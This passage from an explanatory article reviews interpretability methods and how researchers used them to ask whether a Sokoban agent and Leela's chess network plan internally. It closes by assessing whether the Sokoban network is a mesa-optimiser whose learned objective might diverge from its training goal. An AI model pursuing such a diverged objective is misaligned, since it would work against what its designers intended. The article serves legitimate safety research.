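The logit lens reads activations without training anything. In many networks, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The output head then turns the final total into a score, or logit, for each move. The logit lens applies the same head to the total after an earlier layer l:

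logits after layer l = Head(h_l)

The result is the move the network would rank highest if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In a position where the best move looks bad at first, we would expect the top-ranked move to change in a late layer if the network is searching, and to remain the natural-looking move if it is using a shortcut.

A large collection of heuristics could also produce a late change in the answer, without any search. Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits and improve their predictions layer by layer. Early layers may also store information in a form that the head can't interpret, in which case the lens gives a meaningless answer. Leela rescales the running total itself in every layer, so the lens has to be adapted for it.

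Probes require the researcher to name a concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions d_1 to d_m and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

h ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m

For any input, nearly all the coefficients f are zero. Researchers look at the inputs that make a coefficient large and guess what its direction represents. A network that searches should have some directions that represent moves in lines it evaluates and then discards, while the directions in a network that uses a shortcut should represent patterns on the current board.

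The guess can easily be wrong. For example, a direction that is active whenever a knight fork is two moves away may instead be responding to the current arrangement of the pieces. The rebuilt vector is also only approximate. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural and rebuilt activations in one transformer layer and found that their distributions differed measurably. If a researcher puts the rebuilt vector back into the network, later layers therefore receive slightly unusual input.

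### Activation patching

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information. In activation patching, they run the network on a clean input and a corrupted version that differs in some detail, and store the activations from one run. They then repeat the other run, replacing selected activations with the stored ones and letting the later layers compute from them. If the output changes, the replaced activations carried information that differed between the inputs and affected the answer.

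*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the original activations were necessary for the answer. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer.

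Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a chess network plays a rook move because either of two follow-ups would win. Noising makes both follow-ups look unimportant, because when a researcher corrupts one, the other still supports the move. Denoising finds both, because restoring either one brings back the move. But if the rook move works only when two conditions hold together, noising finds each condition, while denoising misses them because restoring just one doesn't bring back the move.

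Networks may also contain backup components that become active when others are disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component appeared less than a third as important as it was.

One can test a network for look-ahead by checking whether activations tied to a later move affect its choice of the present one. They should if the network looks ahead, whereas a shortcut based on the present board gives no reason for the later move's square to matter more than other squares. Evidence of search must also show that the network evaluates an alternative line. Cruz, for instance, disturbed the squares of one line and observed whether the network switched to another. Such a switch is suggestive rather than decisive, because a network that merely ranks plausible first moves might switch too.

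### Measuring the effect in log odds

Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of a patch by the reduction in the log odds of the correct move. If the network gives that move probability p, then

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

and the reduction is the log odds before the patch minus the log odds after it. Suppose p falls from 0.50 to 0.20. The log odds fall from ln(1) = 0 to ln(0.25) = −1.39, a reduction of 1.39. In other words, the patch has divided the odds by four, from 1:1 to 1:4.

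If the network had started at p = 0.98, the same fourfold reduction in the odds would have lowered the probability only to 0.92. Measured by probability, the first patch looks more than five times as large as the second, although both had the same effect on the odds. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer measures based on logits because a transformer's components mostly contribute by adding to the logits, and how far an addition moves the probability depends on the starting probability. With only two possible moves, the log odds equal the difference between their logits. Zhang and Nanda (2023) also found, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer.

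Any damage that makes the network's output more random lowers the log odds of a correct move that the network had favoured, so a large reduction needs to be compared with the effect of damage elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues compared the effect of a future move's square with the largest effect among the 61 squares with no special role in the same position.

### Choosing the corrupted input

Patching can detect only what differs between the two inputs. If the corrupted chess position has a different queen, king and pawn structure, nearly all of the network's activations change, and patching can't isolate look-ahead. The ideal corruption is a small change that spoils the best move for a reason that only becomes clear later in the game.

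Jenner and colleagues automated the choice with the help of a much weaker chess network. They made a few hundred candidates for each position by adding or removing one pawn or moving one other piece. They kept a candidate only if it met three conditions:

- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10%.
- The weak network's log odds for that move fell by no more than 0.2.
- Leela did not judge the new position much better for the player, since a new and obviously stronger move would also displace the old one.

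From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least, because such a change should affect simple heuristics little. The filter does not exclude sophisticated heuristics, however, since the chosen change could still affect a shortcut that Leela has learned and the weak network has not.

Some researchers corrupt language models' inputs by adding random noise to the numbers that represent a word. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In one test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. In another task, noise made a normally helpful component appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's usual mechanisms, and they recommend swapping words instead. In Sokoban, the equivalent is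 to move one box or wall while keeping the level valid.

### Ablation and unnatural activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it with a value from another input. The simplest version sets the activations to zero. However, if a neuron normally varies between 4 and 6, later layers have never received a zero from it, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Replacing the activations with their average over many inputs avoids this problem for a single neuron, although a combination of averages may still never occur naturally.

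Patching can also produce unnatural combinations of activations, even though every copied number comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues give a geometrical example in which the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. If a researcher copies the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0), the result is (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of √2 · r from the centre.

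A patch that moves activations outside their natural range is often harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies activations by a weight matrix W, and the patch adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output stays the same. But an unnatural vector can also activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and this pathway may happen to give the expected answer.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways have no effect on any test prompt and become active only when an intervention pushes the activations out of their usual range. Liu and Chen switched them off to find out which successful interventions had depended on them. The distance between patched and natural activations did not reliably identify these interventions. On one task, interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended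 to produce activations closer to the natural ones than the others did.

A better check keeps every later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect remains. The check separated the two kinds of success well when individual neurons left their usual range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of using an unnatural pathway. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on one task. That method trained an intervention to be effective while avoiding the direction known to work. These models were choosing between two words, so the rates may differ in planners. Still, the result is a reason to trust a simple patch more than one optimised to produce the desired behaviour.

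### Steering

Steering changes activations or weights in a chosen direction to produce a particular behaviour. If a probe's weights for "up" are w, the simplest edit adds w to the activations of a square. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit that makes the smallest change needed to bring the probe's score up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the activation vector, p is the vector of the probe's weights for the intended answer, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of those weights. For example, if h = (−1, 2) and p = (3, 4), the score h · p is 5. To raise the score to 30, the edit adds (30 − 5)/25 = 1 times p to h, which gives h′ = (2, 6) and a score of 6 + 24 = 30. If the score is already at least 30, the edit leaves h unchanged.

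If the activations represent a plan that the network follows, steering one part of that plan should produce a coherent new course of action. If the network chooses each move by a shortcut, the edit may have no effect or only disturb the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a high edit strength (α) could make the agent act randomly, while a low one might do nothing. Edits that would have trapped a box also tended to have no effect, so the network may still use the representation even when an edit fails. A successful edit shows that a direction in the activations can control behaviour, but not that the network had compared the new plan with its old one.

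### Reading the weights

The weights don't change with the input, so inspecting them can reveal the mechanism itself. The Sokoban network is convolutional, so it applies the same small tables of weights, called kernels, at every square. A kernel computes a square's new activation from the old activations of that square and its neighbours.

If a row of five squares has activations 0 0 1 0 0, a kernel that gives weight 1 to the left neighbour and 0 to everything else produces 0 0 0 1 0, which shifts the 1 to the right by one square. If the 1 represents a box on a planned route, this kernel represents the effect of pushing the box right, which is part of a transition model. In a 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels in the Sokoban network that encode how each action changes position.

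If a network used a simple shortcut, one would instead expect its weights to connect some feature of the board fairly directly to a move, without repeatedly extending a route. Kernels that extend routes are not enough for a search, which must also compare them. Weights are also hard to interpret on their own. The kernel above means "push right" only if the mark represents a box on a route, and researchers must establish that from the activations. Some weights may also have little effect on the inputs the network receives.

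When researchers already have candidate mechanisms in mind, they can project the weights onto them. This means finding the mixture of candidate patterns that comes closest to the actual weights. The connectivity networks had one pattern for matrix powering, the identity matrix I, and another for the degree shortcut, the all-ones matrix J. Suppose a small block of weights is

```
3.1  0.9
1.2  2.8
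```

The closest mixture is 1.9 · I + 1.05 · J, which has 2.95 on the diagonal and 1.05 elsewhere. Each entry differs from the real weight by 0.15. The squared differences add up to 0.09, compared with 19.7 for the squared weights, so the two patterns account for more than 99% of the weights' sum of squares. The coefficients indicate how strongly the network relies on each mechanism.

A close fit is weaker evidence in a small matrix. On average, two patterns account for half of the squared weights in a random 2-by-2 matrix, but only 0.5% in a random 20-by-20 one. Projection finds only the mechanisms on the researcher's list. Even if those mechanisms account for most of the weights, the small remainder may still determine the network's answer on unusual inputs.

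### The three-step procedure

Bush and colleagues combined several of these methods into a procedure for deciding whether a network plans. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The procedure looks for each of these properties:

1. Probe for planning concepts. The researcher chooses quantities that a plan in this environment would need, and tests whether probes can read them. For Sokoban these were the direction of the next push from each square and the direction from which the agent will next enter it.
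2. Watch plans form. The researcher reads the probes after each round of computation and looks for routes that grow, meet an obstacle and change. Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds, and measured whether the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved.
3. Intervene on the plans. The researcher edits the represented plan and checks whether the agent carries out the new one.

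For the last step, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels of each of two types, then rotated and reflected each level to make eight versions. Every level had a short route and a longer one, for the agent in one type and for a box in the other. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size. These succeeded in up to about a third of cases, compared with 56% to 99% for the probe's vectors, depending on the layer and the type of level.

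The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is the weakest, and comes mainly from examples in which a better route replaces a poor one. A network could make such improvements through local corrections, without comparing the outcomes of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value in a network of the same design and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The procedure can therefore provide good evidence that a network has a plan that affects its behaviour, but not that it searches.

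### What each method can distinguish

| Method | What it can distinguish | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Extra thinking time | A fixed answer from one that improves with computation | Search from gradual improvement by heuristics |
| Larger instances | A rule tied to the training size from a method that scales | A shortcut from an exact method that has run out of layers |
| Counterexamples | One specified shortcut from methods without its flaw | Search from shortcuts that nobody has thought of |
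| Linear probes with baselines | Information made readable by training from information plain in the input | A plan in use from a by-product |
| Logit lens | A move favoured early from one that emerges in later layers | Search from the combined effect of many heuristics |
| Sparse autoencoders | Recurring components of the activations, without a list of concepts | A future move from a present pattern that accompanies it |
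| Patching and ablation | Activations that affect the move from those that don't | A normal mechanism from one that only the intervention activates |
| Steering | A representation that can direct behaviour from one with no influence | A plan chosen by comparison from one formed without it |
| Reading weights | Step-by-step extension of a route from a direct link between board and move | Mechanisms in regular use from idle ones |
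| Projecting weights | The relative strength of the listed mechanisms | Mechanisms missing from the list |
| Three-step procedure | A developing plan that guides action from future moves that are merely decodable | Search among plans from repeated correction of one plan |

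## How does a trained network plan in Sokoban?

Researchers have studied one Sokoban network design with nearly every method in the previous section, from watching its moves to reading its weights. The network lays out routes for the boxes, extends them from both ends and withdraws those that run into walls, without an external search program. At several points, though, it uses a rule of thumb instead of comparing outcomes as a textbook search would.

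### The network and its training

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the design and named it DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The most successful version, DRC(3,3), is named for its three layers and the three times it runs through them before every move. Each run is called a tick. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board, so the network has 96 channels in all.

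At every tick, a layer receives an encoded picture of the board, the output of the layer below, and its own output from the previous tick. (The first layer receives the output of the third instead of a layer below.) From these inputs it computes four grids for each channel, i, j, f and o, and then updates two more:

c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c_new)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The grid h is the layer's output, and c is a second memory that matters less. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the c carried over from the previous move with its average value, the network's performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to h, the network solved no levels.

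The layers use kernels of 3 by 3 squares, so each operation can spread a mark by only one square. The network also feeds the average and maximum of each channel back into the layers, which gives every square a rough summary of the whole board.

Training was model-free, which means that nobody gave the network a transition model or trained it to predict the next state. It learned from rewards alone. In the version that Taufeeque and colleagues trained, each step cost 0.1, a box pushed onto a target earned 1, a box pushed off a target lost 1, and finishing the level earned 10. A clean solution of 30 steps therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. The network also outputs an estimate v of the return it will get. After an action a that led to a return g, training changes the weights in proportion to

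(g − v) · ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. If the return beats the estimate, the action becomes more likely. Nothing in this signal describes how the board changes after a push.

Guez and colleagues argued for judging planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly because of how it works inside. They proposed three signs of planning: the agent copes with new situations, learns from little data, and does better with more time to think. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the standard generator. The planning agent with a learned model from *Imagination-Augmented Agents*, retrained under the same conditions, solved 84%, and a network whose structure imitates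 a planning algorithm solved 56%.

However, a large ResNet, a convolutional network with no memory between moves, solved 96%. Success on ordinary levels is therefore weak evidence that a network uses its memory to plan. Harder levels separate the designs better. Guez and colleagues made a medium and a hard set by filtering out levels that trained agents could solve. The percentages below are for Taufeeque and colleagues' networks, with and without six extra thinking steps at the start.

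| Levels | ResNet | DRC(3,3) | DRC(3,3) with thinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 97.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Medium | 59.4 | 76.6 | 81.3 |
| Hard | 26.2 | 42.8 | 49.7 |

### Thinking time and pacing

The gain from thinking steps is modest, but it occurs where one would expect planning to help. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. Without thinking steps, the network failed some levels that it solved with six. In those failed attempts, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early. A box pushed straight to the nearest target can block the way for the others, and the extra thinking steps seem to prevent this mistake. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps.

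The network also delays without prompting. On some levels, the agent walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box. The penalty of 0.1 per step should discourage this habit during training. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels and found that most began in the first five steps. They proposed that pacing postpones irreversible moves until the plan is ready.

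Several results support the idea that moving in cycles gives the network extra time to plan. Forcing the network to spend six thinking steps before moving eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. When each cycle was replaced with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. On hard levels, probes that read the plan had an F1 score of 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at comparable moments outside cycles, so cycles tend to begin when the plan is poor. The score then rose by 0.96 points a step during cycles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere.

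In the most direct test of why the agent walks in circles, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new copies of the network that could also stand still, at a penalty between 0.05 and 0.1 per step. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on the two hardly changed. Some cycles are probably accidents, but most seem to give the network time to compute.

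Pacing explains why thinking steps help, but it doesn't reveal what the network computes in that time.

### Plans in the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan inside their own DRC(3,3), using probes to predict the agent's next entry to each square and the next box push from it. Both probes scored far higher than probes on the raw board, with little difference between the three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on hard levels, excluding the first five steps, when the plan was still forming. The probes' F1 scores were 86% for box pushes and 72% for the agent's moves.

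Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes as arrows on the board, and the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plans for boxes contained far fewer mistakes than the plans for the agent's steps, and the mistakes usually disappeared later. From tick to tick, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

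In one level that Bush and colleagues made by hand, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This short route was impossible because the box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have reached the far side of the box to push it onward. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, they added boxes, removed the agent from the board, or made walls appear and disappear during play, and the plans adjusted. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the network corrects its plans.

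Researchers tested whether the network uses the plan by editing the plan to send the agent, or a box, along the longer of two routes. The success rates by layer, in percent, show where the evidence is strongest.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
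| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors' success rates varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 38 points for the agent's route in layer 3, so some of them probably worked quite often. Merely disturbing the short route may be enough to send the agent the other way. The result for a box's route in layer 3 is the clearest, because random vectors almost never worked there.

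Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps early in training. When probes could read a copy's plan more accurately, that copy gained more from extra thinking time. This fits the idea that thinking time helps by improving the plan, although many abilities improve together during training.

A network can form a readable plan without repeatedly refining it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on all layers of their ResNet and predicted future box pushes with an F1 of 84.5%. The ResNet computes a new plan at every move, building it up from layer to layer within a single pass, and the plan does not improve over the first steps of a level.

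### Path channels

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels and found that many stand for a single direction of movement. If a box-down channel is active on a square, a box that reaches that square will go down. Suppose a box in the top left corner has to go down twice and then right twice. An idealised plan looks like this:

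```
box-down      box-right
1  .  .       .  .  .
1  .  .       .  .  .
.  .  .       1  1  .
```

These channels are called path channels. Twenty of them represent pushes of boxes, 10 represent the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. The network's other 37 channels mostly mark targets and other objects, hold the next move, or have no clear meaning.

The network uses several channels for each direction, which allows a mark to travel more than one square in a tick as it passes from layer to layer. Having several channels also lets the network store plans for different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover 10 to 50. Suppose one box must be pushed right across a square, and another must later be pushed down across the same square. The network stores the downward push in a long-term channel, and the active short-term channel for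 "right" stops it from moving into a short-term channel until the first push is over.

The network then turns the plan for the boxes into a plan for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so some kernels copy the box-down plan, shifted up by one square, into an agent-down channel. Other kernels connect the agent to the box. Another set of channels picks out the move planned for the agent's current square, and the network spreads this signal over the whole board for the output stage to read. As the agent and the boxes move, each new view of the board erases the completed part of the plan.

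To test whether the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current input. This removes the memory but keeps the activations fairly normal. Erasing all 59 path channels this way lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%.

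They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. In the scores below, an edit is successful if it could produce any of the alternative moves.

| What they edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |
| Next-move channels, at the agent's square | 98.9 ± 0.4 |
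| Next-move channels, spread over the board | 99.7 ± 0.2 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes pick up both channels that carry the plan and channels that only correlate with it. The agent-movement scores support this, but for boxes the margins of error overlap. The probe scores are also the best results from the 2024 study. When that study required one particular move, the scores averaged 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. The near-perfect scores of the next-move channels provide little evidence about planning, because these channels lie just before the output.

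A channel that predicts a push might only describe the current board. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues used a linear model to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board, with and without the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the average correlation was 66% with the future moves and 21% without them. A simple description of the board clearly isn't enough to explain these activations, though a more complicated one might do better.

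### How a route grows

The first marks come from the image of the board. The encoder has two convolutions with no non-linear step between them, so one can combine them with the following kernel into 9-by-9 tables of weights. These tables respond to boxes, targets and the agent by activating a few squares next to each.

Linear extension kernels then lengthen the marks in a straight line, like the shifting kernel in the previous section. Some extend them forward from a box, and others backward from a target. Turn kernels pass activation from one channel to another, for example from box-right to box-down, so a route can change direction.

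On their own, these kernels would extend a route through targets and walls. The encoded picture and the channels that mark targets cancel this extension by adding negative numbers at the squares where a route must stop.

These kernels look tidy partly because they are averages. Most individual kernels are shifted by a square or cover one or two squares more than the ideal version. But four other networks trained from different starting weights also developed path channels and similar averaged kernels, so the method does not seem specific to one training run.

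### How the network drops a route

Negative values also let the network abandon a route that has failed. Each direction has one kernel that extends routes forward and one that extends them backward, and both spread negative values as readily as positive ones. If a route ends at a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route and weakens it square by square.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20-by-20 level. A route growing backward from a target reached a junction, where it could continue straight up or turn. It went straight, hit a wall, turned and hit a second wall. Negative activation at the second wall then spread back to the junction and weakened the branch that went straight. The other branch became active, grew, and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack,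 and its plan went through the wall.

They repeated this test on steps, taken from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. Making that square positive stopped the fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. Short-term channels also receive negative values for other reasons, such as competition between routes.

This is a limited kind of backtracking. The alternative at a junction reappears because the branch that suppressed it has weakened. Unlike a textbook program, the network has no list of untried branches.

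### How one route wins

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network represents several plans at once or has a mechanism for choosing between them. Partly for this reason, they concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search. The 2025 study found that the network does represent several plans at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them, at least for the routes of a single box.

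In an example from Taufeeque and colleagues, a box can reach a target by going down and then right, or right and then down. At the first step, the channels represent both routes with similar strength. The kernels between short-term channels reinforce each direction and subtract it from the others on the same square. Over the next two steps, the stronger route suppresses the weaker one. When they set the kernels between the down and right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

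A small calculation shows why one route wins so quickly. By the end of training, the average weight from a direction to itself was about 0.5, and the weight to another direction was about −0.2. If we ignore everything else in the layer, the strengths D (down) and R (right) change in one round to

D′ = 0.5 D − 0.2 R

R′ = 0.5 R − 0.2 D

Each round shrinks the difference between D and R to 0.7 of its former size and their sum to 0.3. The ratio of the difference to the sum therefore grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If D starts at 0.55 and R at 0.45, R is negative after three rounds. In the real network, other inputs keep the winning direction strong.

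This winner-takes-all pattern appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. It doesn't involve the long-term channels, so the network can still store a later push on the same square.

### Shortcuts inside the procedure

The network follows the strongest route, which is not necessarily the best one. Linear extension kernels have larger weights than turn kernels, so the network usually continues straight rather than turning. In the 20-by-20 level, this preference extended the route past the correct turn, and backtracking corrected the mistake. The preference acts there as a heuristic function because it determines what the network tries first, but it becomes a shortcut when nothing corrects it.

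The network also selects routes by timing instead of comparing their lengths, and it has no visible count of length. Routes grow at a limited speed, so the shortest one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the others.

To separate a route's length from how soon the network completes it, Taufeeque and colleagues gave a box two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They set the network's starting activations by hand so that each route was missing only its last two squares. The network completed both routes but chose the longer one, which had a stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. The network thus follows the route it completes first, or the one with the stronger activation if the timing is close, regardless of length. Because the starting activations were artificial, the experiment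 doesn't show how often this rule causes mistakes in ordinary play.

The network can also be biased toward one of two equally good routes, because the weight with which "down" reinforces itself is larger than the one for "right". The 2024 study also describes a level with two equally good paths where the agent took three steps right, came back, and went left.

Some of the network's choices remain unexplained. Slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, or moving the agent by one square, can change which plan the network chooses even when it does not affect which plan is best. In one level, the agent apparently never stops trying to put two boxes on the same target. A planner that compared complete solutions would reject this plan because it leaves one target empty.

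### When routes get too long

A method that extends routes square by square should work on a board of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with their replacement for the fixed-size output stage, which chose the same move as the original 78% of the time on medium levels. The network solved some levels with three to four times the area it had trained on, including levels with more than four boxes. But it solved only 64 of 484 human-made levels larger than 10 by 10 in both dimensions. It also solved fewer than half of the human-made levels that fit within 10 by 10, so size is not its only difficulty.

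A simpler test uses zigzag levels, where boxes have to travel along a series of lanes and the only difficulty is the distance. The network solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however many thinking steps it received.

The cause is visible in the path channels, where a route's activation weakens as the route grows. On a 40-by-40 level, the route could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards had made the weights strong enough only for short routes. The 2025 study therefore multiplied the kernels that update the layers' memory by a constant. With a factor of 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the backtracking level. The study's main text gives the factor for that level as 1.4, but its detailed account gives 1.2 and shows that, at 1.4, the plan gets stuck in a loop and the rest of the board fluctuates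 chaotically.

Suppose each new square receives 0.8 times the activation of the previous one. After 12 squares, 7% is left (0.8^12). Multiplying the 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 61%. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so the activation grows until it reaches its upper limit. Activation along wrong routes grows too, and negative values may no longer erase it.

The repair is good evidence for the explanation, because Taufeeque and colleagues used the mechanism to predict which weights to change. Multiplying all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well. The repair lets the network handle larger levels, but on much larger ones the activations fade again, and a factor large enough to prevent this interferes with backtracking.

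### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues present the Sokoban network as proof that mesa-optimisers which act in an environment exist, and claim that this settles a question in AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that arises through training, and its objective could differ from the one its designers trained it on.

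The evidence for internal search is fairly good. The network generates alternative routes for a box, tests them against walls, withdraws some and selects one. This goes beyond look-ahead along a single line but falls short of a full search, because the network compares the strength of competing activations on a square, which depends on straightness and timing as well as on where a route leads.

The explicit objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels act like a value function, since targets spread positive values along a route, obstacles spread negative ones, and the network chooses the strongest route. They acknowledge that these values don't include the penalty of 0.1 per step, and the preference for short routes comes only from how fast routes grow. They treat this as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the training reward. One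 could equally say that the network doesn't represent this part of the objective at all, and behaves as if it minimised length because of how its kernels work. That would not count as an explicit objective under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues.

The network estimates its future return at one of its output stages. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted this estimate almost perfectly from activations averaged over the board, probably because these averages reflect how many squares the agent still has to cross. But nothing suggests the network uses the estimate to choose among competing plans.

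The account also leaves out much of what makes Sokoban hard. It explains how the network finds a route for a box, but much of the difficulty comes from having several boxes. On an open floor of 8 by 8 squares, there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 arrangements of one worker and one box, compared with about 38 million with four boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how or when the network switches between boxes. If the network scores complete solutions against an objective, one would expect to find the scoring in the mechanism that controls these switches.

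The network is therefore a mesa-optimiser in the loose sense of a system that has learned to reach goals by planning internally. It only partly meets the stricter definition, because its search over routes is limited and its score mixes progress towards the targets with incidental effects of how the routes grow.

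## Does a chess network look ahead or recognise patterns?

Unlike the Sokoban network, Leela's network chooses each move in a single forward pass and plays against an opponent who can spoil its plans. There is good evidence that it looks ahead in some tactical positions, but learned patterns that span several moves would also produce much of this evidence.

### From the board to a move

Leela's network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has about 109 million weights. For each square, the input records the type of piece there and whether it belongs to the player to move or the opponent. The original version also took earlier positions from the game as input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current position, so that they could alter a position without inventing a history for it. The retrained network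 played as well as the original.

Each of the 15 layers has 24 attention heads, which are separate operations with their own weights that pass information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes an attention score that determines how much information the first square takes in from the second. Each head therefore computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores, and the whole network computes about 1.5 million. A module named smolgen, which ordinary transformers lack, adjusts these scores according to the whole board.

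After the last layer, the network computes two vectors for each square, one for moves that start there and one for moves that end there. The score of a move from square s to square t is

logit(s → t) = a_s · b_t

where a_s is the starting vector of s and b_t is the destination vector of t. The policy head removes illegal moves and turns the other scores into probabilities. A move's score therefore depends only on the final activations at two squares, which led Jenner and colleagues to look for future moves on the squares they involve. A separate value head combines all the squares and outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

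### Learning from a tree search

Leela learns from games in which a Monte Carlo tree search chose the moves. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, the value head learns to predict the result of the game, while the policy head learns to predict how often the search visited each available move. If the search visited move a N(a) times, then

π(a) = N(a) / (total visits)

loss = − sum over all moves of π(a) · ln p(a)

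where π(a) is the target and p(a) is the network's probability for the move. Suppose the search visited three moves 560, 200 and 40 times. The targets are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these probabilities.

These targets reflect a lot of calculation. A capture that looks good at first gets few visits if the search finds a refutation, so training rewards the network for rejecting the capture without running the search. But the targets don't include the lines the search examined. The network can improve by calculating some of those lines itself, or by learning which features of a position make such a capture fail.

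The full engine's moves don't show how much the network can look ahead on its own, because the external search also looks ahead. Without that search, the network must compute anything about future moves in one forward pass.

One pass is enough for very strong play. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer version with 191 million weights. In several elite computer tournaments, the full engine with this network outperformed fields that included Stockfish. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the network alone solves 93.5% of 10,000 puzzles, though this score doesn't show whether it does so by looking ahead.

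### Puzzles that a weak network fails

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they selected positions where a simple rule of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a known principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as a move, so the "third move" is the second move by the player who starts.

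To filter the puzzles, they used a weak network with only 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle if it met three conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
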